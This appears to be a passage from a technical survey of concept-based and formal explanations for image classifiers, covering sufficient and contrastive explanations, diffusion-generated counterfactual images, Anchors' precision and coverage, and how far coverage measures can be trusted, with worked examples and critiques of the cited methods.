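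The two approaches differ if the road is faint, with an activation of 0.2. Erasure can only lower it to 0, so {harbour, boat} is sufficient, with a margin of 6 − 0.6 − 3.5 = 1.9. OPTIMUS-Prime also allows the road to rise to 1, which makes the margin −0.5, so {harbour, boat} is no longer sufficient. The minimal explanations are then {harbour, boat, water}, {harbour, boat, road} and {harbour, water, road}. The last two include the road because it is faint, which erasure could not have shown.

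### Why removing one neuron at a time is enough

Hoarau and colleagues start with all neurons fixed and free any neuron that leaves every margin positive, until no more can go. To see that the result is subset-minimal, we rewrite the margin as

Γₖ(S) = aₖ + Σ_{q ∈ S} g_qk, with g_qk = v_q·Δ_qk − min(0, Δ_qk)

where aₖ is the worst-case margin with every neuron free, and g_qk is the gain from fixing neuron q. A gain is never negative. If Δ_qk is positive or zero, the gain is v_q·Δ_qk. If Δ_qk is negative, the gain is (1 − v_q)·|Δ_qk|, and v_q is at most 1.

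Freeing more neurons therefore never raises a margin, and the earlier argument for deletion applies. If the procedure stops at S, and a proper subset T lacks some neuron q of S, then there is a rival k with Γₖ(T) ≤ Γₖ(S∖{q}) ≤ 0, so T is not sufficient. ∎

The proof by Hoarau and colleagues leaves out the step about gains. Their printed definition of a minimal set is also too weak, since it requires only that *some* member be needed for the guarantee. The set of all four concepts in the ship photograph would meet that definition because the harbour is needed, even though the road is not. The correct condition is that *every* member be needed, and their procedure meets it.

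As with deletion over pixels, one pass is enough, in any order.

### Choosing the order

With only two classes, a smallest explanation is easy to find. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, show that one can sort the features by gain and fix them, largest first, until the margin is positive. In one of their examples, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of four radio stations they like. With nothing fixed, the margin is −12.26, and the gains are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49. The two largest gains add up to 12.33, which is enough to make the margin positive, so knowing that the listener likes the first station and dislikes the second guarantees the prediction.

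With more classes, a neuron has a different gain against each rival, so there is no single correct order. Finding a smallest set becomes an integer optimisation problem, which is impractical for large layers. Hoarau and colleagues propose two rules for choosing the next neuron to free:

- LowGain frees the neuron with the smallest total gain over all rivals. For K classes and r neurons, this takes on the order of Kr + r log r steps.
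- MaxMin frees the neuron that leaves the smallest of the margins as large as possible. It has to compare all candidates again each time, which takes on the order of Kr² steps.

Neither rule always finds a smallest set. Suppose "ship" has two rivals, "car" and "plane", and both margins are −3 with nothing fixed. Fixing neuron A raises only the margin against "car", by 4. Fixing B raises only the margin against "plane", also by 4. Fixing C raises both by 3.5, so {C} is sufficient. But MaxMin frees C first, because that leaves both margins at 1, while freeing A or B would leave one at 0.5. It therefore ends with {A, B}. LowGain finds {C} here, but it can fail on other examples.

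Hoarau and colleagues compared the rules with freeing neurons in index order. The image network distinguishes cats, dogs and birds. The other two datasets are standard ones, a table of wine measurements and a set of small images of digits.

| Data | Features | MaxMin | LowGain | Index order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 3 classes | 13 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 9.8 |
| Digits, 10 classes | 64 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 37.6 |
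| Images, 3 classes | 512 | 353.8 | 372.0 | 434.4 |
| Time per image, last row | | 331 ms | 6 ms | 5 ms |

LowGain is almost as good as MaxMin and more than 50 times faster on the image network. But even the best method fixes 69% of the neurons on average to tell a cat from a dog or a bird. Explanations also get larger with more classes. On artificial data with 64 features, MaxMin's explanations averaged 46 features for four classes and 54 for twelve.

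The heatmaps do not show this length because they combine all the chosen neurons into one picture. The proof also does not extend to the pixels they highlight. The selected neurons guarantee the class, but the method traces them back to pixels with DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, which are ordinary attribution methods. Keeping the bright pixels may not keep the neurons at their values.

### Unbounded ranges and impossible combinations

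The margin test needs an upper limit for every activation. Hoarau and colleagues obtained one by ending their encoder with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Most networks instead use ReLUs, whose output has no upper limit. If such a neuron has a larger weight for any rival class than for the predicted class, the margin over that rival has no lower limit when the neuron varies, so every explanation must include the neuron. If weights were random, the predicted class would have the largest weight for only about one neuron in K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, about nine neurons in ten would have to be fixed.

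Hoarau and colleagues suggest estimating limits from sample images, which would replace the proof with a statistical guarantee. One could also calculate limits from the input, since pixel values have a fixed range. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) illustrates the calculation on a small ReLU network in which a hidden neuron has weights 2, 2 and 1. The second and third inputs are fixed at 1 and the first can vary from 0 to 1, so the neuron's value must lie between 3 and 5. In a deep network, such limits can become very loose, as they do in verifiers.

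Even with good limits, the ranges include combinations of activations that no image produces. Hoarau and colleagues observed that several neurons often respond to the same thing. If two neurons always rise and fall together in real images, fixing one should determine the other. But the margin test still uses the worst value in the second neuron's range, so the explanation may have to include both.

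Ruling out impossible combinations narrows the range over which a set must be sufficient, so a sufficient set stays sufficient and some of its members may become unnecessary. Suppose every picture with a harbour also has water. Then {harbour, boat} is sufficient in the ship example with a full-strength road, because the harbour implies water and the margin is 1.5 again.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured this effect on tables of personal data. They extracted if-then rules from the training data, such as "if the relationship is 'husband', the person is married", and excluded inputs that broke them. For a neural network that predicts income, the average size of the smallest sufficient explanation fell from 7.51 features to 3.00. The average size of the smallest contrastive explanation grew from 1.40 to 2.15, since changing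 only one feature often breaks a rule. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, add that ignoring such rules can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

The distance limits for prototypes already work this way, because they exclude geometrically impossible activations. For ordinary neurons, somebody would have to learn the rules from data. Yu and colleagues found that their rules held for about 99% of new examples, and their method reports which rules an explanation depends on, so a person can check them. But those rules describe tabular data in words such as "husband" and "married", and a person would have little basis for checking a rule about two unnamed neurons.

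## Contrastive explanations against a named alternative class

Removing a contrastive set of concepts only has to change the network's classification to some other class. Someone who asks why the network classified a photograph as a ship rather than a truck has a particular class in mind, and removing concepts may never change the classification to truck.

Suppose the ship head has two rival classes. "Ship" still gets 4 points for a harbour and 2 each for a boat and water. "Truck" gets 7 points for wheels and 3 for a road, and "bird" always has 3.5 points. The photograph contains a harbour, a boat and water, but no wheels or road.

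| Change | Ship | Truck | Bird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 3.5 | ship |
| Remove harbour and boat | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | bird |
| Remove harbour, boat and water | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | bird |
| Add wheels | 8 | 7 | 3.5 | ship |
| Add wheels, remove boat | 6 | 7 | 3.5 | truck |
| Add wheels and road | 8 | 10 | 3.5 | truck |

Removing the harbour and the boat changes the classification to "bird". No removal alone can change it to "truck", because nothing in the photograph adds to the score for "truck". That change requires adding wheels and either adding a road or removing at least one of the harbour, the boat and the water.

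Formally, a set Y is contrastive against class k if

∃x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) and κ(x) = k

The general definition requires only κ(x) ≠ c, so every set that is contrastive against "truck" is also contrastive in the general sense, though it may not be minimal in that sense. If "bird" had 4.5 points, removing the harbour alone would change the answer, but changing it to "truck" would still take two changes.

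The hitting-set duality has a counterpart here. Y is contrastive against k exactly when the features outside Y do not rule out k. The four minimal contrastive sets against "truck" each contain wheels and one of road, harbour, boat or water. The minimal hitting sets of these four are the minimal sets of facts that rule out "truck". One is the absence of wheels, and the other consists of the harbour, the boat, the water and the absence of a road. So "it has no wheels" is a complete answer to "why not a truck?", although it does not guarantee "ship". ViTaX proves this kind of statement about pixels when it rules out one chosen class.

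### What erasing a negative strength can add

When a concept's strength is negative, as it is for "countryside" in the ship photographs, erasing the concept raises its strength to zero, the level of an average picture. Erasure can therefore add a concept, but only up to that level.

Suppose "wheels" has a strength of −0.4 in the ship photograph, and "truck" gets 7 points per unit of strength. Erasure then raises the score for "truck" from −2.8 to 0, which is still less than the 3.5 points for "bird". For the "truck" score to reach 7, the strength would have to rise well above average, which erasure cannot do. If few pictures in the dataset contain wheels, a picture with average strength probably shows nothing a person would call a wheel.

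For a linear head and an erasure method with additive effects, the worst-case formula from the full check also determines whether erasing concepts can raise k above the current class. If erasing every concept whose removal helps k still leaves k behind the current class, erasure cannot make k the answer. Otherwise, k can overtake the current class, but a third class may still score higher than both. Signed concepts are therefore most useful when the picture is already close to the alternative, as when the network narrowly mistakes a truck for a car.

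### Fault-lines

*CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early method that can both add and delete concepts. It defines a fault-line as a minimal set of such changes that changes the network's answer to a chosen class. For example, adding stripes turns "dog" into "thylacine", an extinct marsupial, and removing bumps turns "toad" into "frog". The fault-line from "goat" to "sheep" adds wool and removes the beard and horns.

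The method collects the image regions that most influence each class and groups similar ones into clusters, which serve as concepts. TCAV then selects the concepts that matter for the current class and for the chosen one. The lists δ_pred and δ_alt contain the sizes of the changes to these two groups of concepts, and the method minimises

α·D(δ_pred, δ_alt) + β‖δ_pred‖₁ + λ‖δ_alt‖₁

D depends on the scores of the two classes after the changes. It should be smallest when the chosen class leads by at least a margin τ. In the paper's description the original class leads instead, which is probably a mistake. The other two terms add up the sizes of the changes and push most of them to zero.

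These penalties favour short explanations but do not guarantee minimal ones. With equal weights, changing two concepts by 1 each is penalised less than changing one concept by 3, although the second explanation is shorter. The loss also compares only two classes, so a third class could score highest. Akula and colleagues acknowledge that turning the goat into a sheep may take several changes beyond those in the fault-line, in which case the fault-line is not a contrastive set.

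The fault-line method was tested on VGG-16 with 80 ImageNet classes and 57 concepts. Noisy concepts and fault-lines were removed by hand because no automatic way was found. The main measure was how well people could predict the network's answers after seeing the explanations, which does not test whether the proposed changes alter the class the network assigns.

### Exact changes to a single concept

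With a simpler classifier, the smallest change has an exact formula. *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) classifies pictures using only their CLIP scores for a list of concepts. A language model supplies five concepts per class. *CLIP-QDA* models the scores within each class as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and picks the most probable class given the scores.

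For each concept j, they look for the smallest increase and the smallest decrease that change the label:

minimise ε² subject to h(z + ε·eⱼ) ≠ h(z)

Here z is the list of scores, h is the classifier, and eⱼ means that only score j changes. The lead of the current class c over a rival k, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, becomes

L(ε) = L(0) − ε·(g_c − g_k) − ½ε²·(q_c − q_k)

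where g_c = [Σ_c⁻¹(z − μ_c)]ⱼ and q_c = [Σ_c⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, and likewise for k. This is a quadratic equation in ε, so the lead is zero at no more than two points, unless the concept has no effect on it at all. The nearest point in each direction gives the smallest change.

Raising or lowering the same concept score can change the classification to the same alternative class. Suppose ships and trucks are equally common and have the same average score for "blue", 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for ships and 2 for trucks. Scores far from 0 are more likely for trucks, so the classifier answers "ship" for scores between −1.36 and 1.36 and "truck" outside that range. A picture with a score of 0.5 is classified as a truck if the score rises by 0.86 or falls by 1.86.

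Kazmierczak and colleagues state the result for data that follow the Gaussian model, but the derivation uses only the classifier's parameters, so the formula is exact for this classifier even if the real scores are not Gaussian. A poor fit reduces the classifier's accuracy. On a dataset of monuments with 20 concepts, CLIP-QDA was 89% accurate, compared with 77% for a linear classifier using the same scores. On ImageNet, with 5,000 concepts, CLIP-QDA was only 60% accurate, compared with 81% for the linear classifier.

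The condition accepts any new label, but the explanation reports which label each change produces. For one photograph of a person, slightly lowering "human" gives "car", while raising "leaves" gives "potted plant". The second change answers "why a person rather than a potted plant?" A user could ask about a class of their choice by solving the equation for that class alone and checking that no other class scores higher. However, the method changes only one concept at a time, so it would find no change that relabels the ship photograph as "truck".

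In one experiment, the training pictures contained only black cats and white cars. The classifier mistook a white cat for a car, and slightly lowering the concept "white" changed the answer to "cat".

The smallest changes are less useful for ranking concepts by importance. Kazmierczak and colleagues set the top-ranked concepts to their average scores, one after another, and measured the remaining accuracy, so lower is better. On pictures of cats, dogs and cars, their ranking scored 0.76 with one list of concepts and 0.58 with another. A random order scored 0.83 and 0.75. A ranking by Shapley values scored 0.48 and 0.38 but took about 85 times as long to compute. One reason may be that setting a score to its average is like erasing the concept, while their ranking depends on how close the picture is to another class.

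### Generating a picture of the alternative

Diffusion models can generate the altered picture, which changes to concept scores do not show. These models learn to turn noise into images step by step. To alter a picture, the model adds noise to the original and then removes it, while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the chosen class. By default, this can change anything in the picture.

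Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, limit the push to a few concepts. Their concepts are channels in one layer of the classifier. The channels have no names, so the method shows image patches that illustrate each one. It works as follows:

1. Find the reference picture that is closest in the network's internal representation but receives a different class, and take that class as the target.
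2. Calculate the gradient towards the target class, add it up over all positions in each channel, and select the k channels with the largest totals, ignoring the sign.
3. Set the gradient in every other channel to zero while generating the new picture.
4. If desired, also restrict each selected channel to the region where its gradient is strongest.

The user fixes k in advance, and the method does not look for a smaller set or guarantee that the new picture will get the target class. Motzkus and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table compares guidance through all channels with guidance through 20, with targets chosen the same way in both cases. FID measures how much two collections of images differ in their overall visual statistics, so a lower score means they are more similar.

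| Network | Class changed, all channels | Class changed, 20 channels | FID, all and 20 | Pixel change, all and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.6% | 82.1% | 45.6 and 44.4 | 12,443 and 13,915 |
| ResNet18 | 95.7% | 84.6% | 46.3 and 44.9 | 12,465 and 13,933 |
| Vision transformer | 91.7% | 84.7% | 53.2 and 53.2 | 14,028 and 14,003 |

Allowing fewer channels reduced both the FID and the share of pictures whose class changed. With ten channels, more than 75% of the pictures still changed class on VGG16. Ten concepts may have been enough for the rest too, because removing most of the gradient also weakens the push towards the target, and ranking channels individually could miss a combination that works better.

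Motzkus and colleagues conclude that restricting the concepts makes the changes smaller. The FID results support this for two of the networks, but for those networks, the pixels changed by 12% more. Their example of a water ouzel, a small bird, is more convincing. With few channels, the generator altered the bird's features to make it a sandpiper, but with hundreds, it created an upside-down bird from the upper part of the original.

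### Switches inside the generator

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts instead. It builds a concept bottleneck, a layer with one unit for each labelled concept, into the diffusion model itself. To add a smile to a face, the user switches "smiling" from 0 to 1.

Their general aim is to find a picture x′ that minimises

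λ·L_pred(f(x′), y′) + D(x′, x)

L_pred measures how far the prediction is from the desired answer y′, and D measures how far x′ is from the original picture x. The method uses a mask to approximate this goal. The switched concept guides the generator where the gradient for the target is strong, and elsewhere the generator pulls the picture back towards the original. The result is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible change.

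On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, an external classifier detected the added smile in 97.9% of the pictures, compared with 99.8% for L-DVCE, a method without a concept layer. The average pixel change was 31% smaller than with L-DVCE. Because the target in this test was itself one of the concepts, the result shows that the switches work, but not which concepts would change an independent classifier's prediction from one class to another.

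Switching one concept can also change others. When Oueslati and colleagues made a woman's face male, the generator kept her long hair but removed her makeup, because makeup is more closely associated with women in the training data than long hair is. When they tried to add beards to women's faces, the external classifier detected a beard in only 1.3% of the results, compared with 74.8% for L-DVCE. They count the low rate as an advantage, since bearded women are rare in the data and L-DVCE's pictures contained visible artefacts. But it is a drawback for explaining a classifier, because testing whether the classifier responds to beards or to male faces requires pictures in which the two occur separately.

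### Did the named concept change the class?

The classifier may assign a generated picture to the new class for a reason the explanation omits. Suppose a user asks a generator to add wheels to the ship photograph, and it also adds a road because wheels usually appear on roads. The head gives "truck" 10 points and "ship" 8. The user would conclude that wheels are enough, although the answer would have stayed "ship" without the road.

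The cause may even be invisible, because a generated picture could contain the tiny changes of an adversarial example alongside the intended concept. Motzkus and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because the signal would have to be present in the gradients of both the classifier and the diffusion model and then survive the conversion into pixels.

The objection is more serious because, for the last 50 steps of generation, they drop the restriction to k channels and use the full gradient. They report that this causes no visible change in meaning but makes the picture more likely to be classified as the target class. So in at least some pictures, the selected concepts were not enough to produce the target class, and refinements that people would hardly notice changed the classification.

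The check compares how much each channel contributes to the classifier's answer before and after the edit. The selected channels changed far more than randomly chosen ones, though they were not always the ones that changed most. This is evidence that the edit affected the intended concepts, but it does not show that the edit would have failed without the changes in other channels.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that an altered picture can be realistic and close to the original but still adversarial. They want explanations to be faithful to the model, easy to understand and varied enough to reveal several causes. To test faithfulness, they train a copy of the classifier to imitate its answers, starting from different random weights. They then count how many of the pictures that changed the original classifier's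 answer also change the copy's. A change that exploits a quirk of one set of weights should usually not affect the copy's answer.

The table compares SCE, the paper's method, with DiME, an earlier diffusion method. Some of the face images have an artificial copyright tag that correlates with smiling.

| Test pictures | DiME: class changed | DiME: also in the copy | SCE: class changed | SCE: also in the copy |
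|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smiling or not | 100% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 92.6% |
| Faces with copyright tags | 88.5% | 12.4% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Tissue samples | 93.0% | 44.6% | 53.0% | 100% |
| Artificial squares | 31.9% | 28.4% | 100% | 96.1% |

On the tagged faces, DiME changed the classifier's answer for nearly nine pictures in ten, but only about one in eight of those changes carried over to the copy. A high rate of changed classes is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. The comparison may favour SCE, because SCE also uses a trained copy to search for its pictures. If the original classifier relies on roads to recognise trucks, the copy will probably learn to do so too, and the picture with the unrequested road would then pass the test.

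A second check by Bender and colleagues addresses the objection more directly. It uses data where one feature is known to dominate the classifier's decision and measures how often the generated picture changes that feature. On the artificial squares, the classifier relied mainly on background brightness. The background was never the main change in DiME's successful edits, but it was in SCE's at about the expected rate. Bender and colleagues also measure whether an edit concentrates on one attribute or spreads over many, which would help expose the added road if "road" were among the attributes. Both checks require labels or a separate model for the features, so they cannot detect a cause that nobody has listed.

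Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, build a check into the count of successful edits. Their method, DiDAE, moves an embedding z along a single concept direction v,

z′ = z + δ·v

and a diffusion decoder turns z′ into a picture. An edit counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its answer for that picture and the intended concept demonstrably moved. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, this produced 40 verified changes for a direction labelled "tracks". The pictures also showed that the automatic labels were unreliable. "Tracks" stood for a central view down a receding railway line rather than for rails in general, and "bin" changed the body of the car.

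This kind of verification rules out edits that left the named concept unchanged, but other concepts may have changed too. In the ship example, wheels appeared and the classifier's answer changed, so the edit would count as verified. To find the mistake, someone would have to remove the road from the generated picture, keep the wheels, and run the classifier again.

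## Trade-offs between length, faithfulness and coverage

An explanation that holds for one photograph of a ship may fail for another. A researcher can often make it hold for more photographs by adding concepts, which makes it harder to read, or by letting it be wrong some of the time. Length is the number of features or concepts in an explanation. Faithfulness is measured as the share of tests in which the explanation's claim about the model came true. Coverage is the share of images to which the explanation applies. Whether a longer explanation covers fewer images or more depends on the definition of "applies", which differs between methods.

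### Precision and coverage in Anchors

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built this trade-off into Anchors, their method of 2018. An anchor A is a list of conditions that the explained input meets, such as "contains a boat". For inputs x from a chosen distribution,

precision(A) = Pr(κ(x) = c | x meets A)

coverage(A) = Pr(x meets A)

The user sets a minimum precision, such as 0.95, and the search looks for the highest-coverage anchor that reaches it. The search estimates precision from samples, so it can show only that an anchor very probably reaches the minimum.

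The ship head from earlier adds 4 points for a harbour and 2 each for a boat and water, and predicts "ship" when the total exceeds 3.5. If each concept appears independently in half of all pictures, four of the possible anchors compare as follows.

| Anchor | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 100% | 62.5% |
| Boat | 50% | 75% |
| Harbour | 50% | 100% |
| Boat and water | 25% | 100% |

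The search returns "harbour" when the minimum precision is 95%. If the minimum is lowered to 60%, it returns the anchor with no conditions, which covers every picture and is uninformative.

Adding a condition never raises an anchor's coverage, because every picture that meets the longer anchor also meets the shorter one. The search therefore tends to return short anchors, although it does not minimise length. If 5% of pictures showed a harbour and 30% showed a boat on water, "boat and water" would be a better anchor than "harbour" despite being longer.

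### How much a permitted failure rate saves

An anchor with a precision of at least 1 − δ is a δ-sufficient set, which means it may fail to keep the class in at most a share δ of cases. The ship head has too few concepts to show how much shorter an explanation can be when such failures are allowed. Suppose instead that a head gives one point for each of 101 concepts and outputs "ship" if at least 51 are present. The photograph contains all 101, and each free concept is present or absent with equal probability.

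| Permitted failure rate δ | Concepts needed | Probability of "ship" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 21 | 99.1% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 95.9% |
| 0.10 | 13 | 91.7% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 76.5% |

Allowing a 1% failure rate removes 30 concepts from the explanation, and raising the rate to 5% removes only five more. The strict explanation is long because it must hold even when every concept it leaves free is absent, which almost never happens.

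This reduction depends on the free concepts varying independently. If the other 85 concepts in the third row always appeared and disappeared together, the 16 fixed ones would fail half the time. Concepts in photographs tend to appear together, as ships and the sea do, so a failure rate calculated by drawing concepts independently can be far too low.

Bassan and colleagues compared three search methods on the same real, ordinarily trained neural networks. SIS looks for small sufficient subsets of the input, and gradient search uses the network's gradients to choose the pixels. The table gives the share of features in the explanation, then the share of explanations that stayed sufficient when an attack slightly changed the other pixels.

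| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.35%, 98.08% | 0.87%, 84.64% | 0.15%, 77.32% |
| Anchors | 8.98%, 97.51% | 20.88%, 86.47% | 20.29%, 88.94% |
| Gradient search | 40.36%, 97.56% | 60.7%, 92.41% | 78.97%, 90.92% |

Larger explanations were more faithful on the two photograph datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, going from almost none of the features to a fifth raised faithfulness by nearly 12 percentage points, and going on to nearly four fifths added only two more. On CIFAR-10, going from almost none to a fifth added about two points, and going on to three fifths added another six. On the digits there was no trade-off, since the smallest explanations were also the most faithful. These comparisons are between methods rather than values of δ, and a method that searches poorly can produce a longer explanation that is no more faithful.

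Measured faithfulness also depends on the test. For the digits, 97.51% of the Anchors explanations held under the attack and 91.06% held when the other pixels took random values, but only 16.06% held when those pixels turned black. Gradient search fixed 40% of the pixels and did only slightly better on the black-pixel test, at 16.72%. The attack can change each pixel only a little, whereas turning the other pixels black deletes most of the digit.

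The precision that Anchors targets depends on how it draws its samples. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors kept 10% of the words, and only 35.24% of its explanations stayed sufficient when Bassan and colleagues replaced the other words at random. A version that samples similar words as replacements kept 18% of the words, but only 28.55% of its explanations stayed sufficient.

### Which explanations recur across a behaviour

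Canizales and colleagues measure coverage over a behaviour, such as all the images of frogs that a network labels "frog". An explanation covers an image if it is one of that image's minimal explanations and its concepts have the same signs in that image. An explanation's individual coverage is the share of the behaviour's images that it covers.

Their first measure, Generalizability@K, tests whether the most common explanations depend on the sample. They split the behaviour's images at random into two parts, list the K most frequent explanations in each part, and calculate

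Gen@K = (number of explanations on both lists) / (number of explanations on at least one list)

Two lists of five explanations score 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four explanations and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three. Canizales and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 5 and report that the most frequent explanations stayed stable in most cases, although some combinations of search and erasure method scored zero. Longer explanations tend to score lower because two explanations that differ by a single concept count as entirely different.

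With thousands of possible explanations, the lists would almost never overlap by chance, so the researchers take the overlap as evidence that the explanations apply to unseen images. The score supports a narrower claim, because it compares two rankings from the same behaviour, and any explanation that covers nearly all the images will rank high in both parts. A more direct test would be to count how many images in one part the top five explanations from the other part cover.

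### Covering a behaviour with a short list

The second measure, Maximum Coverage@K, is the largest number of images that any K explanations cover between them:

MaxCov@K = max |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ … ∪ B_K|

where Bᵢ is the set of images covered by the i-th explanation on the list. Finding the best list is NP-hard, so Canizales and colleagues build it greedily. At each step they add the explanation that covers the most images not yet covered.

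The greedy method does not always find the best list. Suppose {harbour} covers photographs 1 to 4, {bay} covers 1, 2 and 5, and {sea} covers 3, 4 and 6. With K = 2, the greedy method picks {harbour} first and covers only five photographs, although {bay} and {sea} together cover all six.

But the greedy list can't be arbitrarily bad. Let M be the largest number of images that K explanations can cover, and let mᵢ be the number covered after i greedy steps. The best list covers at least M − mᵢ images that the greedy list has missed so far. One of its K explanations must therefore cover at least (M − mᵢ)/K of them, and the greedy step gains at least as many. Each step thus reduces the shortfall to at most 1 − 1/K of its previous size, so

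m_K ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/K)^K)·M

The greedy list reaches at least 67% of the maximum coverage for K = 5 and 65% for K = 10. As K grows, this guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it. A greedy list that covers every image has already reached the maximum.

For each of the four behaviours in the main results, at least one erasure method reached full coverage with five explanations or fewer, and the next-best method did so with ten or fewer. No erasure method was best in every case. A few explanations covered much of a behaviour, while many others covered only a handful of images each. For the cats that VGG19 classified correctly, the most common sufficient explanation under orthogonal erasure was {milk}, which covered 57% of the images, and the next covered 11%.

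### Short explanations of one kind make the other kind long

For the frog images that zero-shot CLIP classified correctly, coverage depends strongly on the erasure method. The table gives the explanation with the highest coverage in each case. A minus sign marks a concept with negative strength.

| Erasure method | Sufficient | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | {reptile}: 94% | {reptile, insect, snail, −pigeon, −beef, −wheat}: 10% |
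| SpLiCE | {reptile, marsh, snail, cricket, aquarium}: 2% | {reptile}: 99% |

The duality between the two kinds of explanation accounts for this pattern. A contrastive explanation must share a concept with every sufficient explanation, so if an image has six sufficient explanations and no two of them share a concept, each of its contrastive explanations needs at least six concepts. With orthogonal erasure, {reptile} is sufficient for most frogs, but so are other small sets, such as {snail, −wheat} in 57% of the images, and a contrastive explanation must include a concept from each set that is sufficient for its image.

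With SpLiCE, by contrast, erasing "reptile" alone changes the class in 99% of the images, and erasing "cricket" alone does so in 85%. Every sufficient set for an image must contain all the concepts whose erasure alone changes its class, so sufficient sets become long and few images share the same one.

The same network and photographs give two opposite accounts, one in which "reptile" is enough and one in which the frog needs several concepts together. Choosing by coverage would mean taking the sufficient explanations from the first row and the contrastive ones from the second, but these two sets cannot both describe the same computation.

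### Images that never entered the count

Canizales and colleagues excluded images that even the full vocabulary did not explain, so their coverage figures apply only to the remaining images. For zero-shot CLIP, up to a quarter of the dataset failed the vocabulary size test under a single erasure method. If a behaviour lost a quarter of its images this way, a list with a reported coverage of 100% would cover 75% of the behaviour's images.

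Some of the groups were also tiny. The group of deer that VGG19 classified as cars probably contained five images, since its published coverages are all multiples of 20%. The group of horses and similar animals that CLIP classified as cars probably contained nine, since its coverages are all multiples of one ninth. Five explanations can always cover five images if each image has at least one explanation, and a random split of five images leaves two or three on each side.

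In larger groups, full coverage is easier to reach than it sounds because there are so many candidate explanations. Saturation tries every explanation found for one image on all the others. After saturation, the lakes that VGG19 classified as pasture had an average of more than 10,000 sufficient explanations per image. Five explanations that each covered 60% of a behaviour, independently of one another, would together cover about 99% of it. When thousands of explanations are available, a short list that covers everything may be one of many equally good lists, and its concepts may be no more important than those on the others.

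### Whether an explanation belongs to its behaviour

An explanation could have high coverage because it fits almost any image. Canizales and colleagues tested this by pooling the images of several behaviours and recalculating individual coverage. Coverage fell considerably and the skew largely disappeared. They take this as evidence that the explanations are characteristic of their own behaviours.

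Some of this fall in coverage is certain in advance. If {reptile} covers 94% of 700 frogs and none of 700 cars, it covers 47% of the pool, as intended. But the explanation could miss the cars simply because "reptile" has negative strength in them, and the count treats a different sign as a different explanation. The fall would then show that frogs resemble reptiles more than cars do, but would not show how the network uses the concept.

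Research on language models gives a reason to want a stricter control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, which are small groups of a network's parts that seem responsible for a task, in five models on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. When the parts were whole blocks of the network, the circuits were very consistent, and blocks that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit.

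But the circuits were not specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks did, on average. When the parts were single neurons, the result was the reverse. A task's own circuit mattered far more to it than the others did, but the recurring neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit. (These figures come from one of the two methods that Li and Subramani used to find circuits. With the other, the gap for whole blocks was 5.4 points.)

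The equivalent test for concepts would keep the images fixed and change the explanation. For the frog images, one could compare how often {reptile} preserves the answer "frog" with how often a common explanation from another behaviour, such as {taxi}, does. If {taxi} did nearly as well, we would learn little about frogs from the high coverage of {reptile}. The signs would not matter, because the test only measures whether the class stays the same. This control seems particularly important for the satellite images of annual crops that VGG19 classified correctly, where the sufficient explanations with the highest coverage are {modest}, {memorial}, {jacket} and {ghost}, each with at least 86%.

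### Why short sets score higher

Canizales and colleagues found that explanations of one or two concepts had higher individual coverage than those of three or more, and concluded that searching for large explanations is unnecessary. Short explanations are easier to read. The researchers cite work by Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues in which most people preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts and were most accurate with at most eight. Most of the explanations Canizales and colleagues computed have eight concepts or fewer. However, their comparison of coverage favours short explanations for reasons unrelated to how the network works.

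Minimality has the largest effect. A set of concepts counts for an image only if no smaller part of it is also sufficient for that image. Since {reptile} alone is sufficient in 94% of the frog images, any longer set that contains it can be minimal in at most the other 6%. Suppose that among 100 ship photographs, the harbour alone is sufficient in 60 and the boat alone in 30, with 15 photographs in both groups. The two together are sufficient in 90, but they form a minimal set only in those where neither is sufficient alone.

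| Set | Photographs where it is sufficient | Photographs where it is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| {harbour} | 60 | 60 |
| {boat} | 30 | 30 |
| {harbour, boat} | 90 | 15 |

The pair is sufficient in more photographs than either member alone, but it has the lowest coverage of the three. This is because the 75 photographs in which one member is enough by itself don't count towards the pair's coverage.

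A pair of concepts can have high coverage even when neither is sufficient alone, so minimality doesn't put every long set at a disadvantage. But longer sets also tend to cover fewer images because the signs of all their concepts have to match. If each concept independently had its usual sign in 80% of the images, a single concept would match in 80% of them and a set of six in only 26%.

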